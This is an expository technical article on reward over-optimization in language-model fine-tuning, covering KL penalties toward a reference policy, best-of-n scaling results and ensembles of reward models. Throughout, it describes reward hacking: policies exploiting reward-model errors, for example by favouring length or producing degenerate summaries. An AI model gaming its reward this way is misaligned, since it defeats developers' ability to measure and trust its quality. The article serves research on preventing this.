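# Reward-model ensembles and KL penalties as limits on reward over-optimization in language-model fine-tuning

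## Learned rewards and what happens when they are optimized too hard

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained language model so that its answers score well on a reward model, which is a learned measure of quality. Up to a point, the answers improve as the score rises. Past that point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a failure called reward over-optimization. Two defences are an ensemble of reward models, in which several models score the same answer, and a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the score the further the fine-tuned model moves from its starting point.

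### From human comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x) for response y to prompt x. Researchers measure how much training changes the policy by comparing it with a frozen reference policy, usually the model as it was when reward training began.

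Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they rely on human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, most of them from the fine-tuned model. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the fine-tuned model, called the policy, to raise that number.

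The Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, gets from rankings to numbers. It gives every response a hidden score r, and it makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human choice. It is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point lower. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero of the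 scale is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

The reward model is an estimate of noisy judgments. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the model's errors are also systematic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then had labelers improve summaries with minimal edits. When the edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. This bias toward length does little harm when the reward model only grades ordinary summaries, but it matters a good deal once training searches for whatever scores highest.

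### Two ways of pushing the score up

Most of the older experiments use a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced it. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores each finished response. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score at each token (a word or piece of a word). A token's advantage is how much better the result was than that estimate. An update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Because a single unchecked update could change the policy drastically, PPO removes any gain from pushing the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2. The old probability comes from the policy that wrote the current batch, so this clipping slows the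 drift from the reference policy but does not limit how far it can eventually go.

Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. Raising n applies more optimization pressure. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change which response is kept. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the selected response outscores a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or up to 80% for n = 4. The method requires generating n responses for every answer delivered.

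### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Both procedures produce a policy that differs from the reference policy, and the usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y from π of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/2. A policy that gives the good answer with probability 3/4 then has a KL divergence from the reference of 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats. A policy that always gives the good answer has a divergence of log 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum for this reference. The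 divergence can be larger when a policy favors answers that the reference rarely gives. If the reference gives some answer once in a million draws, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of 13.8 nats.

For best-of-n there is a standard value, and its derivation is short. Line up all possible responses by score and let u be a response's position in the line, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands at u with density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it. That density is exactly the probability ratio in the KL formula, so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over best-of-n winners. The average of log u for those winners is −1/n, which leaves

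KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Stiennon and colleagues gave this formula in an appendix, and later papers used it as an exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two draws coincide, and a reference policy with few possible answers breaks that assumption badly. In the two-answer example best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, which gives:

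| n | probability of the good answer | actual KL (nats) | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.685 | 1.403 |

The actual divergence never exceeds 0.693 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For longer responses, where drawing the same text twice is very unlikely, the formula is close to the actual divergence. It gives 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000.

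### Over-optimization, measured

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against an early reward model, varying how strongly they optimized, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, human preference diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. One heavily optimized policy summarized a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a string of complaints and a plea for help. It wrote similar summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent.

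Human labels are too expensive for drawing whole curves this way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect systematically, and they replaced the human labeller with a reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues as the "gold" reward and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team held out 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n and by PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards along the way. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design, explains that the gold model is generally much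 larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and the gap in size imitates this.

One sampled prompt from the best-of-n runs was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy reward rose to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold reward rose again to 0.55. Rewards on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

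The averages fit two simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the gold reward of that initial policy to zero. Then the gold reward R follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

with constants a and b that differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at the start and b how strongly over-optimization drags it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, so its decline is more gradual. Its formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep slope, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

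The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran n up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve's predictions held up. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. Larger models had a smaller b and so tolerated more optimization. More preference data helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

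Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence as a general measure of how hard a policy has been optimized. It orders runs cleanly within one method, but PPO moves much further in KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and also for the same damage from over-optimization. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. In PPO each step starts from the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without altering the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour and add little KL. The two methods look more alike when compared by proxy reward, although PPO then reaches a higher peak in gold reward.

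The gold reward eventually falls instead of levelling off, which simple noise in the proxy reward would not explain. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward would select partly for noise, but the gold reward would still rise on average. With equal variances, it would rise by half a point for each extra point of proxy reward. So either the reward model's errors do not behave like this noise or something else is at work. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to the second, because optimization moves the policy toward responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where what it learned no longer applies. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

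The gold model in this design is a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so the two may share errors that people would notice. The experiment also leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what they want. The basic shape has nonetheless held up on newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M, though plain log M fitted almost as well on the smallest proxy. In their theoretical model, which assumes normally distributed rewards, the useful amount of KL divergence grows only with log M, so ten times as much preference data allows about 2.3 more nats of safe optimization.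 They selected among sampled responses and did not train policies, so this figure is untested for PPO.

### Two names and two remedies

Many papers, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), use "over-optimization" and "reward hacking" interchangeably. Gao and colleagues treat over-optimization as a special case of reward hacking. Reward hacking is any behaviour that earns proxy reward in a way the designers would not endorse, such as padding an answer because the reward model favours length. Over-optimization is the stretch of optimization where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. The distinction is worth keeping because a policy may pad its answers while their overall quality is still improving, which is reward hacking but not yet over-optimization.

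Over-optimization comes from responses that the reward model scores too highly. One remedy is to train several reward models on the preference data and treat a high score as unreliable when they disagree. The other is to penalize the policy for moving away from a trusted starting point, since most of the reward model's training examples lie near it.

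## The KL penalty toward a reference policy

A KL penalty puts a price on leaving the reference policy. Without it, training looks for the policy π with the highest average proxy reward r. With it, training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over the responses that the policy writes. The weight β is a price in reward points per nat. At β = 0.5, a policy that moves two nats away from the reference has to earn more than one extra point of proxy reward to come out ahead.

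Nobody can sum over every possible response to compute the KL term, but a single sampled response gives an estimate of it. A policy writes one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of the probability ratio is therefore a sum:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the training code adds the reward model's score at the end of the response and subtracts β times the bracketed difference at each token. Suppose the reference gives some token a probability of 0.2. If the policy has raised this to 0.6, the code subtracts 1.10β from the reward when the policy writes that token. If the policy has lowered it to 0.1, the code adds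 0.69β. The penalty can therefore be negative for individual tokens, but its average over the policy's own responses is never negative.

### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes three lines of algebra. Define a new policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

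r = β log( π*/π_ref ) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective, the reference policy cancels:

J(π) = E_π[ β log( π*/π_ref ) + β log Z − β log( π/π_ref ) ] = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the unique best policy, and its score is β log Z.

The best policy is the reference policy with every probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. A response that the reference never gives still has zero probability, however high its reward. Two responses with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) use this property in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* to explain why this kind of training can preserve several different correct solutions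 to a problem. A response that is ten times rarer than another under the reference needs 2.3β more reward to become equally likely.

An example with three responses shows how much the tuned policy depends on β. The reference policy gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.90, a better answer with probability 0.099 and a strange answer with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 6, respectively. Suppose the first two rewards are correct, but the strange answer is a hack whose true reward is 0.

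| | reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary answer (proxy reward 1) | 0.900 | 0.837 | 0.683 | 0.038 |
| better answer (proxy reward 2) | 0.099 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 0.031 |
| hack (proxy reward 6) | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.113 | 0.931 |
| average proxy reward | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.77 | 5.69 |
| average gold reward | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 6.21 |

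The hack's proxy reward is 5 points higher than the ordinary answer's, but the reference policy makes the ordinary answer 900 times as likely. At β = 1, the reward difference multiplies the hack's odds by e^5, or about 148, so the hack remains less likely. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000, and the hack becomes more likely. The two are equally likely at β = 0.74. As β falls, the gold reward rises slightly and then collapses, which is over-optimization. The better answer gains probability only while the hack remains rare. No value of β removes the hack, but some keep it rare, and a developer who sees only the row of proxy rewards can't tell which.

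### The reference as a prior

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior over texts, the exponentiated reward as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a text is acceptable and set the probability of "yes" to exp(r), which requires rewards of zero or less. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the posterior is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

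Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes average reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and nobody wants a language model that can produce only one sentence, however good. Researchers have seen milder forms of it, such as repetitive and less fluent output, in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. On this account, the KL term turns a search for the best text into an update of a distribution. Korbak and colleagues also note that some methods minimize a divergence from a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning, and that these methods work about as well. They conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because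 it maximizes reward.

The Bayesian reading also separates choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the target in training. The second failure is common. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, estimated the best achievable reward at each KL divergence by sampling many texts from the reference and reweighting them by e^(r/β). Policies trained on 2 million samples fell well short of that estimate, although longer training largely closed the gap.

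Applying the same reading to the three responses shows its weakness. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because Z absorbs it, so we can subtract 6 to make all the rewards zero or less. The likelihoods are then 0.007 for the ordinary answer, 0.018 for the better one and 1 for the hack. The hack therefore counts as certainly acceptable, and only its low prior probability keeps its posterior probability down. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the likelihoods, which is equivalent to counting the reward model's score twice. The prior covers only texts. A Bayesian who doubted the reward model would also want a distribution over reward functions, which the formula does not include. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given, although policies can exploit its errors, and that their account offers little guidance on choosing β.

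### Where the penalty came from

From the start, distrust of the reward was part of the motivation for the KL penalty. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) wanted to improve a neural network that had learned to write melodies from examples. Its tunes wandered and repeated notes, so they rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They did not think these rules captured what makes a melody good, or that the examples were sufficient, so they kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalized KL divergence from it. They borrowed the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller is penalized for departing from its default behaviour. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the original network's.

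Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used the same penalty to train a chatbot in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained it on a fixed collection of conversations between people and more than 40 dialogue models, with rewards for signs of enjoyment such as positive sentiment and long conversations. Because the system could not try out its own replies during training, it tended to overestimate the value of replies that the collection barely covered. They countered this with a KL penalty toward a pretrained language model. They also estimated each value several times with random parts of the network switched off and kept the lowest estimate, which is similar to taking the lowest score in an ensemble.

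Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the penalty to fine-tuning with the kind of reward model used today. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles, and gave three reasons for the KL term. It encourages variety, because the penalty falls when the policy spreads its probability over more texts. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks it is also part of the goal, because labelers judged only style and the team relied on the reference model for coherence and relevance.

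A coding error accidentally tested the last of these. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL term, so the policy sought the lowest-rated text while still writing natural English. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not protect against a bad reward.

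### In what sense it limits impact

In AI safety, an impact penalty discourages an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. It needs a baseline, a measure of deviation from that baseline, and a weight. In the KL penalty, these are the reference policy, the KL divergence, and β. The KL penalty also shares the appeal of impact penalties, because a designer can apply it without knowing in advance what the agent might do wrong.

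KL divergence measures how much the distribution of text changes, not the consequences of the change. If the reference chooses between two equally good wordings half the time each, a policy that always uses the first has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference, though readers are no better or worse off. If the reference gives dangerous medical advice once in 1,000 answers, a policy that gives it once in 50 has a divergence of only 0.04 nats, although people receive twenty times as much dangerous advice. The penalty is therefore about seventeen times larger for the harmless change than for the dangerous one.

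The penalty also does not account for uncertainty in the reward. If two responses have the same reference probability and the same score, the optimal policy makes them equally likely, even if one resembles thousands of the reward model's training comparisons and the other resembles none. Through a mathematical duality, the penalty can be interpreted as protection against the worst case in a particular family of reward errors, but that family depends on the reference policy, not on what the reward model has learned. In practice, the penalty is a rough proxy for uncertainty because most of the reward model's training comparisons lie near the reference policy. It is a weaker proxy when the comparisons come from another model.

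### Choosing the reference

The reference can be a pretrained model, which continues text of any kind, or an instruction-tuned one, which developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the instruction-tuned model as the common choice, and a simple calculation supports it. Suppose that a pretrained model answers a question directly 5% of the time and otherwise rambles, while the instruction-tuned model answers directly 90% of the time. Raising direct answers to 95% produces a KL divergence of 2.65 nats from the pretrained model but only 0.02 from the instruction-tuned one. A penalty toward the pretrained model therefore heavily penalizes following instructions at all, and a β small enough to allow that change also allows equally large changes that exploit the reward model.

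The drawback is that the policy inherits the habits of its reference. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers from two starting models, and in their method the starting model also serves as the reference. Policies that started from the pretrained model copied 71% of their sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Those that started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries copied only 6% and 30%, and they paraphrased, often badly. The team checked 30 summaries per policy on each dataset. For the policies that mostly copied, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 11 and 20 for the others. Labelers preferred the mostly copied summaries in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons, though Ziegler and colleagues suspect that this was partly because copied text is quick to check. The experiment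 changed the starting point and the reference together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

Developers can also build a reference policy specifically for the penalty. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on books, then sharpened its output probabilities so that the penalty favored more typical continuations. In the 2019 chatbot work, researchers averaged several dialogue models, weighted by a measure of their quality, in the hope that the mixture would be a more robust prior than any single model.

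### A price or a cap

A developer can replace the KL penalty with a KL budget, a fixed cap on KL divergence, and maximize proxy reward within it. When the cap binds, the best policy is again the reference multiplied by e^(r/β), with β set so that the policy's KL divergence equals the budget. In the example, a budget of 0.49 nats gives the same policy as a penalty with β = 1.

A KL penalty and a KL budget respond differently when the rewards change. Doubling every score has the same effect on a penalized policy as halving β, which in the example makes a mild problem severe, while the best policy under a budget doesn't change. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's own responses. Extreme scores make the difference larger. If the reward model gave the hack 60 points instead of 6, the policy with β = 1 would produce it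 practically every time. Under a budget of half a nat, its probability could not exceed 0.13 whatever its score, because raising a one-in-a-thousand response any further uses more than half a nat by itself. However, a budget doesn't keep the policy near the reference when there is little to gain. If the three rewards were 1, 1.01 and 1.02, a penalized policy would hardly move, while a policy with a budget would use all of it on differences that are probably noise.

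Ziegler and colleagues used both a fixed and an adaptive penalty coefficient β. For summarization, they fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. After each update, a controller raised β if the divergence was above the target and lowered it if it was below, by at most 2%.

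The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher β reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. The experiments of Gao and colleagues do not support this claim.

### How large the budget should be

Until recently the size of the budget was a matter of trial and error. The rule that it should grow with log M comes from a model by Aouad and colleagues, which treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, and the developer has M comparisons and a budget of K nats. They prove that no policy can improve on the reference by more than

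σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The two terms inside the minimum are limits set by the KL divergence and by the comparison data. Shifting a normal distribution upward by s standard deviations gives a KL divergence of s²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats allows an improvement of at most √(2K) standard deviations. This agrees with the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. For the second limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. About 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of that many normal draws lies roughly √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average.

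The attainable gain therefore grows as √min(log M, K). With 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand relevant to each prompt, log M is 6.4 nats, and a larger KL budget would add no gain. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come close to the bound, but there the useful budget grows with log √M, which is half as fast. The theory therefore shows that the useful budget grows logarithmically with M, but leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of two. It doesn't determine the budget's absolute size either, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

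To test the rule, they took 1,000 opening prompts from a public collection of user conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model that served as the reference. The gold model compared these responses in 300 pairs per prompt. Smaller datasets used fewer prompts, still with 300 pairs each. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest gold reward, and plotted that n against M. They repeated this with the policy π* itself, computing it exactly on each pool of responses by multiplying every response's weight by e^(r/β).

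For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels and best-of-n, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Reweighting gave almost the same results as best-of-n. The √log M curve explained 98.9% for the middle-sized proxy and about 97% for the largest, and its advantage over log M was statistically significant for both. When noise flipped a third of the labels, it explained between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M did slightly better on the smallest proxy.

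This is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for a particular budget. Each curve peaks in gold reward, which a developer with real users can't see, so the experiment shows how well a policy would do if optimization stopped at exactly the right time. The experiment also varied only the number of prompts, not the number of comparisons per prompt. The theory predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues measured a fall, because its proof assumes that the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. It can be used to predict when further optimization stops helping, but not how much harm it does.

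### Which recipes still use it

The penalty is still standard in accounts of training on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, includes it in the basic objective because a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Some training for mathematical and scientific reasoning does not follow this practice.

Much of that work builds on GRPO, a variant of PPO that drops the value function and instead samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. GRPO's published objective still subtracts β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed this term. It explains that training on human preferences aims to adjust behaviour without straying far from the initial model, whereas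 a model that learns long chains of reasoning can end up far from it, so the restriction "is not necessary".

The same recipe also replaced the reward model, because reward models are prone to reward hacking, with a rule that gave a response 1 if its final answer matched the known solution and −1 otherwise. This removes much, but not all, of the reward error that the KL penalty guards against. The team rewrote problems to have whole-number answers, to avoid mistakes in reading formulas, and adjusted the reward for overlong responses because a crude penalty disrupted training. It also found another way to preserve variety, the first reason Ziegler and colleagues gave for a KL term. In early runs, the policy's responses to a question became nearly identical. PPO's usual clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 in one round of updates, so unlikely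 tokens are slow to become more likely. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability kept the responses more diverse.

With a 32-billion-parameter base model, the full recipe scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. In the published breakdown, the 20-point gain comes from changes in clipping, sampling, loss weighting and the treatment of long responses. The breakdown doesn't separately measure the effect of removing the KL penalty, so the experiment shows that training can succeed without the penalty but not that removing it helped.

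Later work has often adopted the change along with the rest of the recipe. *UloRL* (2025), on training with very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) repeats the explanation that divergence from the initial model is acceptable in reasoning training. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO by default, with an exact-match reward and no KL term.

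Despite its title, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps the penalty but lowers it on tokens where the pretrained model was uncertain, so that the policy can explore there. This beat the standard penalty on addition problems, but the method relies on the pretrained model's confidence being justified and does not correct for overconfidence.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues kept an explicit KL term in all their graph-search runs. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two separate groups of rewarded actions, GRPO found both groups at any β above zero. They also observe that a policy trained without the term usually ends up fairly close to the reference, because training starts there and rarely runs to convergence.

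These recipes cover tasks whose answers a program can check, so they provide little evidence about training against a learned reward model. They are also a small sample of what developers do. *DAPO* says that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two leading reasoning models of the time, left out key details of their training.

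## Ensembles of reward models and cautious ways to combine their scores

The KL penalty applies equally whether or not a reward model's score is well supported. Ensembles are meant to distinguish these cases by comparing the scores of several reward models.

### What a single score leaves out

Training on comparisons returns one reward function, although many others would explain the same human choices almost as well. Suppose that the more careful answer was also the longer one in nearly every comparison. A function that rewards care and a function that rewards length then fit the data equally well, and they differ only on answers that are long and careless. Bayes' rule keeps both. It gives each candidate reward function r the probability

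P(r | data) ∝ P(r) · Π_i P(choice i | r)

where P(r) is how plausible r was before anyone saw the data, and the product multiplies the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the recorded choices. This distribution is the posterior over rewards. Under it a response has a range of plausible scores, and the range is wide when the data say little about that kind of response. An ordinary reward model reports one number from somewhere in the range.

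The probabilities that a reward model assigns to comparisons don't show whether it lacks relevant training data. When a model gives each of two responses a 50% chance of being preferred, labelers may be evenly split on the pair, or the training data may contain nothing like it. More comparisons would resolve only the second case. Uncertainty that more data could remove is called epistemic, and this is the kind an ensemble should expose.

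Performance on held-out comparisons does not show how differently reward models will behave when outputs are optimized against them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models on the same comparisons of summaries. The 3-billion-parameter versions matched 71.4% of human choices on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that, among reward models that differed only in their random seed, the one with the worst validation loss did not lead to over-optimization, while others with better losses did. A developer choosing one of these models by validation loss could easily have picked one that led to over-optimization.

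An ensemble is a rough way of sampling from the posterior over reward models. Each member fits the comparisons, so the members should agree on any score that the comparisons determine. Other scores depend on random details of training, and the more these details vary between members, the more of the uncertainty appears as disagreement.

### Ways to build an ensemble

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, five reward models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the head, the final layer that turns the model's internal representation into a score. Each was trained on the full set of comparisons, because smaller training sets give worse models. This method requires five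 fine-tuning runs, and all five models must score every response during policy training.

These members share everything the language model learned in pretraining, including its flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using different starting weights and different samples of web text. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size, and built ensembles whose members differed in either the pretraining or the fine-tuning seed. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds were more robust, but few developers could afford to pretrain a large model five times. The team released all 15 pretrained models.

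Other ensembles avoid loading several full models by sharing one backbone, the language model without its head. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the parameter counts. Let M be the size of the backbone, L the size of a head and A the size of an adapter, a small trainable addition to the backbone. An ensemble of k separate models has k(M + L) parameters. One backbone with k heads has M + kL, and one backbone with k heads and k adapters has M + kL + kA.

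The usual adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 8, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The table applies these counts to five members on a 7-billion-parameter backbone that passes 4,096 numbers to the head.

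| construction | what differs between members | parameters in memory |
|---|---|---|
| separate fine-tuning runs | head's starting weights, data order | 35 billion |
| separate pretraining runs | the same, plus pretraining text and all starting weights | 35 billion, after five pretraining runs |
| shared backbone, five heads | the head | 7 billion + 20,000 |
| shared backbone, five LoRA adapters | the head and the adapter | about 7.35 billion if each adapter is 1% of the backbone |
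| Bayesian last layer | a whole distribution over the head's weights | 7 billion + 17 million |

Zhang and colleagues used ensembles of three reward models with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They could score best-of-n samples with three separate models but could not load them all during PPO, where they used ensembles with a shared backbone instead. With best-of-n, separate models and LoRA adapters did best. In PPO, policies trained with LoRA adapters averaged 4.35 on a benchmark of multi-turn questions, and those trained with several heads averaged 4.20. The difference was no larger than the two standard errors combined. Training only the adapters did not work well because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards, so the team first fine-tuned the whole backbone with three heads on one set of comparisons, then trained the adapters on another.

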